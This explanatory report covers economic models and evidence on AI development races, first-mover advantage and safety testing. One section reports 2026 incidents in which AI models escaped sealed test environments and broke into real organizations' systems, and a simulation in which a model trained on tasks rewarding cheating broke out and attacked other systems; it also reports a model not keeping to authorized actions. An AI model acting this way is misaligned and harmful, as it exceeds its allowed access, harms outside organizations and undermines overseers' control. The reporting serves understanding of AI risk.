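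Catherine Bobtcheff, Raphaël Levy and Thomas Mariotti are less optimistic about disclosure in *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races* (2025). Their firms receive private signals about a risky project that is worth the same to all of them, and the first to invest takes everything. Choi and colleagues describe this as an extreme case of their own setting, with perfect correlation and the largest possible first-mover advantage, but without any harm to society. Disclosure can reduce inefficient pre-emption in that race or make it worse. The winner's curse gives firms one reason to wait, because a firm that finds itself first may be first because its rivals have seen bad news. Disclosure that removes this worry can also remove that reason to wait.

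### Did developers learn from each other in 2026?

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began searching its own test records on July 23 for cases in which a model had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. It found that in six of 141,006 runs, across three incidents, a model had gone on to break into a real organization's systems.

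Ordinary checks would probably have missed the incidents. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4 percent chance of including any of the six. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two affected organizations that Anthropic first reached hadn't noticed anything.

There is good evidence that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review, although it comes mainly from Anthropic, which says so in its July report and again in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The timing fits, and Anthropic gains no obvious advantage from crediting a competitor. The dates also rule out the possibility that the review was prompted by Irregular, an outside firm that tests models for several developers and was involved in the incidents. Anthropic notified Irregular on July 27, three days after finding all three incidents.

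The link between the disclosure and the pauses is less direct. The rival's failure led Anthropic to search its own transcripts, and after finding suspicious ones it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23. It also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By August 31 it had resumed the evaluations and most of the training, with new monitoring in place. In April, without any prompting from a rival, Anthropic had frozen changes to its training environments for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them.

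OpenAI paused in response to its own models' behavior. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) describes a two-week pause in developing the company's models, though Axios reported in August that the pause covered only reinforcement learning aimed at deployment.

Google learned from a supplier, Irregular, at the end of July about three break-ins by its Gemini model in May. Irregular told Google after learning of the Hugging Face attack, The Irish Times reports. Irregular informed every affected developer in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). That would include Meta, whose August 5 announcement Reuters covered in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Anthropic's message to Irregular may also have helped prompt these notifications, but none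 of the companies has said so. Google and Irregular then changed Google's testing process, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*.

Sources disagree about how much the developers had in common. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) traces the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to a misconfiguration involving Irregular. Reuters and Anthropic say that OpenAI's models got out by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, while Anthropic's used a connection left open by mistake. If they are right, Anthropic was looking for the problem OpenAI had when it found a different one.

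In the model, a rival's failure changes only how likely a firm thinks its own technology is to be unsafe. Other developers also learned from OpenAI's disclosure where to look for problems, which in the model's terms improved their tests. Anthropic later used the published details to build a simulated version of the Hugging Face incident. A language model that it had deliberately trained on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating broke out of the simulated environment and attacked other systems. The publicly available Claude models that it tested didn't misbehave to the same degree. A simulation run by another language model is limited evidence, but Anthropic could use it to check whether a rival's failure applied to its own products.

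None of these events shows free-riding, in which a firm holds back a release to see what happens to its rival. These developers were all testing their models at the same time and learned from each other's failures by accident. Anthropic interrupted tests and training, and its product teams paused work on most new features during a security effort that began in April, but neither of its two posts mentions holding back a model to see how a rival's release went. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the whole industry to slow down, and Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* attributes his call to the series of break-ins. But he was proposing that all firms wait together, not that some wait while another goes first.

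The model also assumes that everyone finds out by the end of the first period whether an early release was safe. That is plausible for a catastrophe but much less so for smaller failures, which would be more useful warnings. A company that waits to learn from its rivals depends on their willingness to disclose such failures. In 2026, Anthropic took about three months to discover its earliest incidents, and Google's became public only in September, after a Wall Street Journal report. Google told The Guardian, in a report carried by The Irish Times, that it had seen no need to disclose them publicly because its models had done no damage.

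## What changes when rivals are equally capable and their products interchangeable?

Companies that use similar methods may build systems with the same flaws, and they may also end up about equally capable, with products that customers can hardly tell apart. Equal capability and interchangeable products would both affect the race even if the systems had no flaws in common. Neither is guaranteed, since a company with much more computing power can build a more capable system using the same design as its rivals.

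Choi and colleagues' main model assumes that developers are equally capable and their products interchangeable. In other models, capability differs between developers, and an extension of the Choi model shows what happens when competition lowers profits.

### Safety in a close race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models teams that race to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by skimping on safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates the model in a few equations.

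Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing, and if e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

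Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake it with a safety level just below s − Δ. Overtaking gives the runner-up about s − Δ, while losing gives it (1 − e)s, so it will overtake if s is greater than Δ/e. The leader can therefore stay ahead only by keeping its safety down to

winner's safety = Δ/e

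or to 1 if its lead is greater than e. When e is 0.5, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.6, and a lead of 0.1 allows only 0.2. If the teams are exactly level, both choose no safety at all and disaster is certain. Neither can prevent it alone, because a team that chose to be safer would lose to one that was not.

Two teams with random capabilities are μ/3 apart on average. The table uses Bova and colleagues' formula to show the average risk of disaster as the spread shrinks.

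| Maximum capability (μ) | Average gap | Risk of disaster, e = 0.5 | Risk of disaster, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 23% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 42% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 67% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 93% | 97% |

Lowering μ brings the teams closer together and makes skill count for less compared with risk-taking. But the formula for the winner's safety contains only the gap and e, so a small gap is enough to make the winner unsafe.

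The result depends on how much teams mind losing (e). If e is 0.1, a lead of 0.1 is enough for complete safety. The result also depends on the strong assumptions that the slightest advantage wins the whole race and that each team chooses its safety level once, without being able to respond to the other.

### Rivals that can respond

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that start at the same level and advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The risk of disaster depends only on how advanced the leading firm is, so a second firm at the same level adds danger only by giving the first a reason to continue. When the risk is low compared with the profit from further progress, each firm continues whatever its rival does, but when the risk is high, each would stop if the other did.

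Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and the risk eventually outweighs the gain from continuing, the technology stops advancing between two limits. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. The upper limit is where a firm would stop if its rival were equally advanced and about to stop too. At the upper limit, a firm can safely stop first because its rival will see it stop and do the same.

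One of the paper's examples shows how much competition for customers can raise the risk of disaster. If the firms split the market equally regardless of their technology, they stop after 1.0 units of time, when the cumulative chance of disaster is 22 percent. If better technology wins a larger share (with a sensitivity of 1 in its formula), the limits on stopping time are 1.9 and 3.5 units, with cumulative chances of disaster of 44 and 78 percent respectively.

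Fudenberg and Koh also show that either the firms stop together at the upper limit, or one settles for second place and the other stops below that limit. Equilibria in which the firms finish level are therefore always more dangerous than those in which one finishes ahead.

### Is it easier to slow down with a lead?

Fudenberg and Koh reach a different conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, firms can slow down, pause and resume, and disaster is possible only above the rising safety threshold.

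In the equilibrium with restraint, two equally capable firms develop at full speed until they reach the threshold, then advance only as fast as it rises. If they start slightly above it, both pause until it catches up. If they start far above it, both race, because a long pause would sacrifice too much growth and wouldn't remove the danger from what they have already built.

When one firm is behind, it races until it catches up. The leader may also race at first. If it is close enough to the threshold and to its rival, it then pauses or advances with the threshold while the follower closes the gap. Fudenberg and Koh prove that a leader that would race at one gap would not pause at a wider one. A leader with a large advantage has more to lose by letting its rival catch up.

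The figures for one leader show why the follower's next move also matters. This leader is at the threshold and slightly ahead, earning about 1.35 times as much as the follower. The table gives the value of the leader's future profits relative to its current profit.

| What happens | Value to the leader |
|---|---|
| The leader keeps to the threshold, and the follower does the same after catching up | 0.370 |
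| The leader races | 0.345 |
| The leader keeps to the threshold, but the follower goes on racing after catching up | 0.340 |

The leader should slow down only if it expects the follower to slow down later. Even then, it may prefer to race if its lead is large enough. With the same parameters and a constant hazard above the threshold, this happens once the leader earns more than about 2.4 times as much as the follower.

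In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the winner gets the full prize however narrowly it wins, so a leader can use its whole lead for safety and still win. But in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, profit depends on the size of the lead, so a leader always earns less by slowing down. Evenly matched firms, in contrast, give up no advantage if they slow down together.

Equally capable companies therefore find it harder to be careful alone but easier to be careful together. The second effect can help only if they can observe each other and the danger is great enough. In the example, even equally capable companies can't sustain restraint if the hazard is below 0.5. The earlier experiment, in which falling behind led people to develop unsafely, also suggests that a large gap can be dangerous, though because of how the follower behaves rather than the leader.

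### Hidden capabilities

*Racing to the Precipice* calls it surprising that information increases the risk of disaster. For two teams with μ and e both equal to 0.5, the average risk is 67 percent if they know each other's capabilities, as in the table. If neither knows anything about capabilities, including its own, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the risk falls to 50 percent. A team has to cut its safety to almost nothing when it knows it is only just ahead, but without information it can't tell how close the race is.

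When firms can respond to each other, secrecy usually makes restraint harder. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* considers a case where a firm's progress becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only when it deploys a system, after a fixed delay. During the delay, a firm can race without its rival noticing. If the threshold rises at half the maximum speed, six months of secret racing gives the firm a lead of three months of full-speed development. Its rival can start racing after finding out, but it can't catch up.

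With the parameters of the earlier example and a constant hazard of 0.9, mutual restraint is possible only if the delay is shorter than about 0.61 units of time. A longer delay would let a firm secretly build a lead that gave it about 2.5 times its rival's profit. Once the hazard reaches 1, restraint is possible with any delay, because the danger alone deters a firm from racing.

In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. In one example, both firms can keep racing until disaster if the delay averages more than 15 units of time. If the average is shorter, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium.

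When firms distrust each other, learning sooner that a rival has stopped can make disaster more likely. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational, and that otherwise the rival will never stop. Rational firms can still agree to stop together if the news that a rival has stopped takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. If the average delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3, a firm would rather keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so neither stops and disaster is certain. Below about 0.56, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a rational rival will find out and follow almost at once.

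### How strong is the motive to be first?

Gan uses a model of three equally capable laboratories to estimate how much of a race comes from the contest for commercial leadership. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its systems more capable. A laboratory that finishes earlier than its rivals is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three.

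The laboratories go faster than they would under a common rule for two reasons. They are competing, and each counts only a third of the extra hazard it creates, because the rest threatens its rivals. Gan compares the two effects using a hurdle, the reduction in cumulative hazard that would persuade a laboratory to delay another month.

| | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on research | Chance of catastrophe |
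|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, with both forces | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Uncounted hazard only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest first reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the improvement a common rule would bring. But if the laboratories already take into account all the hazard they create, removing the contest accounts for only 39 percent of the improvement. The average of the two shares is 65 percent, and it falls to 44 percent if full-speed development carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75.

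Gan assumed that racing laboratories devote half their computing power to research, then chose a contest strong enough to produce that share. These figures therefore don't measure how much actual companies want to be first. If the contest is half as strong, the laboratories devote 8 percent to research and the chance of catastrophe is 49 percent. If the full-speed chance of catastrophe is below about 12 percent, no contest is strong enough to produce the assumed share. The calculation is better evidence that a fast and very dangerous race needs a strong motive to be first than that companies have such a motive.

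In Gan's calibration, a one-year lead over two evenly matched rivals raises a laboratory's chance of winning from 33 to 55 percent. By the same formula, when two laboratories are level, finishing a month earlier raises a laboratory's chance of winning from 50 to about 51.9 percent. For a laboratory that is already three years ahead, another month adds only about 0.4 percentage points. A close contest therefore makes each month more valuable, much as a small gap does in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

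### Products that customers can't tell apart

Interchangeable products affect the race through prices. *AI as a Centripetal Technology* (Turegeldinova, Amralinova and colleagues, 2025) models two firms that use generative AI to make their products. Better AI lowers the cost of each product, but it also pulls both products toward a common template and makes originality more expensive. Fixed costs, such as access to models and computing power, also rise.

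In Harold Hotelling's model of competition, customers' tastes lie along a line, and each customer prefers the product closer to their taste. In a standard version, two firms sell products at opposite ends of the line, and each charges its cost per customer plus an amount t, which measures how much customers care about the difference between the products. Suppose serving a customer costs 10. If t is 4, the price is 14 and each firm, with half the market, earns 2 per customer in the whole market. If the products become more alike and t falls to 1, the price is 11 and each firm earns only 0.5. If each firm also had a fixed cost equal to 1 per customer in the whole market, both could survive before the change but not after it.

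Turegeldinova and colleagues conclude that firms adopt more AI than is good for their joint profits. Each firm keeps its own cost savings but ignores that both earn less when their products become more similar. They also find that prices fall and the market can support fewer firms.

Some evidence suggests that generative AI makes its users' work more alike. Turegeldinova and colleagues cite Liu, Wang and Yang (2025), who found that measures of similarity among restaurants' social media posts fell by 2 to 15 percent when Italy banned ChatGPT in April 2023. But that study concerns businesses that use the same AI product. The argument applies to AI developers only if shared methods make competing assistants seem alike to customers, which the study doesn't test.

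### How lower profits change release decisions

In an appendix, Choi and colleagues assume that competition reduces profit per customer by a fraction ∆ whenever two firms are in the market together. Consumers gain more than the firms lose. Choi and colleagues then ask how a small increase in ∆ from zero changes the firms' decisions to release early or wait.

The answer depends on three levels of test precision. The first two are the limits of the race to the bottom described earlier. Above the first, the two firms together do better by waiting, and above the second, a firm no longer gains by releasing before a rival that waits. Above the third, a firm no longer gains by releasing early when its rival does. Lower profits reduce all three levels, but by different amounts.

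In the case that includes the earlier example (prior risk 0.58), the first level falls further than the second, which widens the range in which the firms race and early release is the only equilibrium. If both firms release early, they compete for two periods instead of one, so waiting together becomes more attractive. A firm that releases alone still has the market to itself for the first period, so it keeps more of its incentive to release before its rival.

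A FOMO-driven race, in contrast, occurs only if a firm gains by joining a rival that has released early. A firm that joins shares the first period at lower profits, so this incentive weakens most. In the case covering the earlier example with a prior risk of 0.63, FOMO-driven races occur over a smaller range.

The table applies Choi and colleagues' formulas to a 10 percent fall in profit, with k at 0.8 and L and δ still at 1. The ranges are values of test precision, β.

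| | No fall in profit | Profit 10% lower |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.58, ρ = 0.75: race with one equilibrium | 0.852 to 0.904 | 0.811 to 0.882 |
| λ = 0.58, ρ = 0.75: FOMO-driven race | 0.904 to 1 | 0.882 to 0.992 |
| λ = 0.63, ρ = 0.5: FOMO-driven race | 0.773 to 0.899 | 0.739 to 0.851 |

At the lower prior risk, the FOMO-driven race now starts with slightly less precise tests but can no longer happen when tests are nearly perfect. At the higher prior risk, insufficient entry where correlation is high and neither firm releases early now occurs over a narrower range of test precision but begins at a lower correlation.

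The wider range for races in the first row doesn't mean that lower profits make firms more eager to release. At a β of 0.83, for example, both firms release early with or without the fall in profit, but after the fall they would earn more if both waited, so the same behavior becomes a race to the bottom. At a β of 0.89, the fall in profit turns a race with one equilibrium into one that the firms could avoid if each trusted the other to wait.

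A larger fall in profit can stop the race. In the earlier example with perfect testing, perfect correlation and a prior risk of 0.55, both firms release early if competition reduces profit by less than about 24 percent. Between 24 and 26 percent, only one does. Above 26 percent, both wait, because the profit from a head start no longer justifies the risk of a catastrophe.

This extension assumes that the two products are equally good if both are safe. If one of two otherwise interchangeable products is slightly better, it might win many customers, which would give firms a stronger motive to stay ahead. *Racing to Ruin* includes this effect, and its example in which market shares depend on technology shows how much further firms may then go before they stop. Interchangeable products are therefore more likely to discourage racing when competition mainly lowers prices than when a small improvement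 can take a rival's customers.

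## Does being first pay, and do developers rush?

Similar technologies give companies a reason to hurry only if the first to release keeps extra customers. OpenAI kept a large lead in customers even after competitors caught up with its technology in 2024, but by 2026 a later entrant had comparable revenue. There is less evidence on whether developers rush, and most of it comes from simulated races, a survey of firms that buy the technology, and release dates that have several possible explanations.

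### Reasons to expect a first-mover advantage

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to figures collected in *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), OpenAI received 39 percent of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023. Microsoft, which builds products on OpenAI's models, received another 30 percent, and Google DeepMind received 7 percent.

These shares are a poor measure of k, the share an early company keeps when an equally good rival enters. GPT-4 was still clearly better than its competitors, and Microsoft could sell AI to businesses that already used its software.

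By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where people compare pairs of answers. OpenAI's best model would be expected to win 55.3 percent of comparisons with Google's best and 57.7 percent with the best from Anthropic, the fourth-placed laboratory. Yet OpenAI had a significant lead in users and revenue, which Korinek and Vipra attribute to its being first.

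An early release could produce a lasting lead because users' requests and corrections show where a model fails, which helps the company improve it. Users may also stay because switching takes effort. A business that has built software around one model has to test it again with another, and a person may not want to give up an assistant that remembers months of conversations.

Economies of scale could extend the lead. Training a model is expensive, but serving one more customer is relatively cheap. The computing power for Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million in 2023, and spending on computing for leading models had been roughly tripling every year. A company with more customers can spread this cost more widely and spend more on its next model. Korinek and Vipra therefore consider the risk that one or a few companies will come to control the market.

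A model can also help build its successor by writing code and running experiments. A company can use a model this way without selling it to anyone, so this benefit gives companies a reason to develop a powerful model first, but not to release it before they finish testing.

### Reasons to doubt it

The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright argue in *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage* (2020) that a lead in customer data lasts only if more data keeps making the product noticeably better. A smart thermostat, for example, needs only a few days to learn what its owner likes, so further data may give its maker little advantage.

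Suppose a product's error rate falls with the square root of the amount of data. A company with a million user ratings and an error rate of 10 percent would need 4 million ratings to reach 5 percent and 100 million to reach 1 percent. A rival with a quarter of the leader's data always has twice the leader's error rate, but customers are more likely to notice the difference between 10 and 5 percent than between 1 and 0.5 percent. Developers can also replace some user data with model-generated text or with tasks a computer can check.

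Technical leads have been short. Anthropic briefly took first place on the leaderboard in March 2024, and Google displaced OpenAI in early August. xAI, founded in March 2023, reached the top three within 17 months. On September 7, 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were tied for first on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with a score of 53. By September 29, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58.

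Open-weight models are also close behind the best closed models. The research organization Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that they lagged by about a year. In October 2025, using a different measure, it put the average lag at about three months. An open-weight model that is good enough for a customer's purposes can take business from the leader without matching it on every test.

Revenue is better evidence than benchmark rankings of whether customers have switched developers. Anthropic released its first Claude model four months after ChatGPT. In August 2026 Reuters, citing a source, put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion at the end of July, while The Business Times put OpenAI's above $40 billion. In late September Axios reported that OpenAI's was close to $70 billion. The companies may count revenue differently, and some of these figures come from unnamed sources, but OpenAI clearly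 no longer dominates as it did in 2023.

How long a company keeps its lead in customers depends on how often they reconsider their choice. Suppose everyone starts with the first company's product, an equally good rival then appears, and customers who reconsider split evenly between the two. After a year, the first company still has 77 percent of the original customers if 5 percent reconsider each month, and 53 percent if 20 percent do. If new customers also split evenly, its overall share would be closer to half in both cases. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) treats easy switching and openness to new companies as conditions for AI's expected economic gains, and both would also reduce k.

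A company could keep most of its early customers and still profit little from having released first. OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92 percent within 20 months of GPT-4's release. Korinek and Vipra note that many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models.

### When similarity makes imitation easier

Similar technologies can lower k by making it easier for customers to switch and by helping a follower catch up sooner. The gain from a head start, Ep, is proportional to (1 − λ + ρλ)(k − ½), so a fall in k can cancel the effect of a higher ρ.

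The table starts with independent risks and a k of 0.8. It shows how far k must fall as correlation rises to keep the gain from a head start the same.

| ρ | k, if the prior risk is 0.1 | k, if the prior risk is 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 0.25 | 0.792 | 0.730 |
| 0.5 | 0.784 | 0.686 |
| 0.75 | 0.777 | 0.657 |
| 1 | 0.770 | 0.635 |

If k falls further than this, more similar technologies weaken the incentive to release early. At a prior risk of 0.1, where correlation adds little to the incentive, the early company's share needs to drop only from 80 to 77 percent to cancel the effect of going from independent to perfectly correlated risks. At a prior risk of 0.55, imitation would have to push the share below 63.5 percent.

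The type of similarity matters too. Two companies that train on the same misleading web pages may share a flaw, but this doesn't make it easier for either to copy the other's product, so it raises ρ without changing k. Publishing an architecture, or letting others train on a model's outputs, can change both. Homogenization is therefore most likely to encourage a race when developers share weaknesses that don't help followers, and when customers seldom switch.

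### People in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. After five rounds, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

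The winner also risked losing everything. This risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. For example, under the 60 percent maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of ending with nothing. The loser received no prize but did not face this risk.

The table shows the average number of points a player would earn if both players chose one option and kept to it throughout.

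| This player / the rival | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe / Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe / Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe / Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe / Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

At the two higher risks, each player does best by matching the other, and both do better if both choose Safe, which is the structure of a FOMO-driven race. At the lowest risk, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does, and both players earn slightly more when both choose it. But the actual players could change their choice every round, and could beat someone who always chose Safe by choosing Unsafe just once.

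Participants chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time in both the 60 percent maximum group and the 90 percent maximum group. Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose Safe more often at 90 percent. Participants' choices in a separate gambling task, which measured their attitude to risk, also didn't predict how they played.

In the 10 percent group, participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. However, the researchers added this group later, and it had a larger share of South Africans (69 percent, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group and 43 percent in the 90 percent group). The differences between the groups were not statistically significant after adjusting for nationality and other characteristics.

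A rival's last move was a better predictor. In the most detailed regressions, players who had just chosen Safe had 1.8 to 1.9 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if their rival had just chosen Unsafe. For a player who would otherwise switch half the time, that means switching about 65 percent of the time. But in the type of regression the researchers had planned in advance, which allows for differences between pairs, the estimate was less than half as large and fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

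The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. Players were less likely to choose Unsafe when they were further ahead, if they and their rivals had previously chosen Safe. This effect was barely significant in one of the full regressions (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). The game's rules could also explain part of it. Since only the winner could suffer a setback, a player who was certain to lose could choose Unsafe at no risk and earn more in every remaining round. Actual races differ, because a company that falls behind can still cause a catastrophe.

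### The same game with language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same game with seven language models instead of people and compared the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini models (three) | 73–83% |

People varied widely around their average. Pham and colleagues found 11 common patterns by grouping similar sequences of play. All 11 occurred among people, but Claude Opus 5 followed only two. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but more than half of its games fitted none of the patterns.

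The rival's previous move best predicted the choices of people and Claude Sonnet 5, while the gap between the players best predicted those of GPT-5-nano. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20 percent of rounds when leading and 33 percent when last. When its instructions described its executive as fond of risk, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent).

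A model can also produce plausible moves without understanding the race. When the researchers tested this with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the game correctly only 22 percent. The results may matter if companies let models make competitive decisions for them. They are a poor guide to how the models' developers behave, because managers at those companies face different incentives.

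### An experiment on correlation

Neither experiment varied the correlation between the players' risks, and doing so could have made little difference under these rules. Unless the race was tied, only the winner risked a setback, and the loser didn't get the prize if the winner failed. In Choi and colleagues' model, by contrast, a safe firm gets the whole market if its rival fails.

A direct test could use their two-period game. Suppose each technology has a 75 percent chance of being unsafe, a catastrophe costs 0.4 times a period's profit, and a company that releases first keeps 80 percent of the market against a safe rival. Testing is perfect and both periods count equally. For one group of participants, the experimenter makes a separate random draw for each player. For the other group, a single draw decides whether both technologies are safe. If one period's profit is worth 1,000 points,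 the average payoffs are:

| This player / the rival | Separate draws (ρ = 0) | One shared draw (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Wait / Wait | 219 | 125 |
| Release early / Wait | 188 | 150 |
| Wait / Release early | 200 | 50 |
| Release early / Release early | 194 | 100 |

The better choice is always to wait when the draws are separate and to release early when the draw is shared. Each player's own risk is 75 percent in both groups, so a large difference in behavior would be hard to explain by attitudes to risk alone. The experimenter could add a fixed payment to make the groups' earnings more similar without changing the incentives.

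Participants should face a new rival each time, because people in the earlier experiment may have been responding to what their rival had just done. They should also state what they expect the rival to do. This would help distinguish people who release early because it benefits them whatever the rival does from those who do so only because they expect the rival to.

If participants saw only the probabilities and had to work out the payoffs themselves, the experiment would also test whether people notice correlation. A company can respond to a high ρ only if its managers realize that their own system's safety is evidence about their rival's.

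### Do firms react to what their rivals adopt?

In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) studied real firms, though these were users of advanced technology, not AI developers. They added an experiment to a Bank of Italy survey and analyzed about 3,080 firms. Each firm estimated what share of similar companies were using AI or robots. Half then learned the actual share from the previous year's survey, and all reported their plans for 2027.

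Firms underestimated their competitors' adoption by 24.6 percentage points on average. Learning the true figure raised the share that planned to use robots by 6.7 points, from a baseline of 38 percent. Cullen and colleagues estimate that when a firm expects one more percentage point of its competitors to adopt advanced technologies, it becomes about 0.7 percentage points more likely to plan to use robots itself.

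The study found no significant effect on plans to use AI, but couldn't rule out a modest one. About half of the uninformed firms already planned to use it. Many were still only experimenting with the technology, which may have made them more cautious about following others.

The robot result could reflect a fear of falling behind, but firms might also take their competitors' adoption as a sign that robots are useful. The effect was somewhat larger in concentrated markets, where competitive pressure should be weaker, though the difference was not statistically significant. Firms were therefore probably responding at least partly to the sign that robots are useful. The study also measured intentions rather than purchases. Buying a robot that others have used for years is much less risky than releasing an untested AI system.

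### Less time for testing

The best-known report of hurried testing came in April 2025, when the Financial Times wrote that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with several months previously. One GPT-4 tester said they had been given six months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

Competition could explain the change, but so could more frequent releases. OpenAI updated GPT-4 seven times in less than 20 months, so it couldn't have spent six months testing each version before starting on the next. A small update may also need less testing than a new model, though this depends on what the update changes.

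The number of days spent testing is an imperfect measure of test precision (β). Automated tests can cover more cases in a week than people could in a month. But Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that reliable testing before release had become harder, partly because models more often detect when they are being tested. A company could therefore test for as long as before and catch fewer problems.

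Bengio and colleagues note that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The two-period model leaves out the option of releasing with safeguards, which lets a company release quickly and keep its place in the market while reducing some of the risk.

### Releases close to a rival's

Developers often release models within days of each other. 9to5Mac reported the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and AFP reported that OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on September 3.

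Some of these coincidences are bound to happen by chance. If four developers each release six important models a year on random dates, a given release has about a 22 percent chance of falling within two days of a competitor's. Developers that receive new chips at the same time or announce products around the same conferences would release models close together more often, even if none of them reacted to the others.

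Korinek and Vipra observe that OpenAI repeatedly updated its models shortly after losing first place on the leaderboard, as it did after Google overtook it in August 2024. This pattern looks more like a response to a competitor than two releases in the same week do. But a company that updates its models every few months will often release an update soon after losing the lead anyway. Even if the release is a response, the company doesn't have to cut testing if the update was already finished.

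Stronger evidence of a developer reacting to a rival comes from late 2025. Google released Gemini 3 in November, and The Wall Street Journal reported in early December that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. Fidji Simo, then in charge of OpenAI's products, told reporters that the code red had helped with the model but wasn't the reason for its release that week. Google's success clearly affected OpenAI's priorities, but the public evidence doesn't establish that it also shortened the safety tests.

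### Delayed and shelved releases

Developers also held models back in 2026. OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters carried on September 28. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorized to do. Earlier in September, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. He also implied the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

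OpenAI got its test results before deciding against the release, like a firm that waits in Choi and colleagues' model. But it had begun selling GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so it lost less by shelving an improved version than it would have by withholding its only competitive product. It might have decided differently if it had been behind.

Other reasons to delay had also emerged. OpenAI had paused some training after its own models misbehaved, and it faced a Senate inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face. In the theoretical model's terms, these events could have raised both the risk OpenAI saw in its technology and the liability it expected. Dario Amodei and Altman had publicly supported a slower pace earlier in September. If each company now expected the others to be more careful, it had less to fear from waiting. A single shelved AI model can't show which of these reasons mattered most.

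A company can cancel a model because it performs poorly or costs too much to run, so a cancellation isn't necessarily evidence of caution. Google, for example, dropped Gemini 3.5 Pro while continuing to release smaller Flash models. Outsiders are also more likely to hear about a delay if the company had already announced the product or someone leaks the decision. Counting known delays is therefore an unreliable way to estimate how often developers put safety first.

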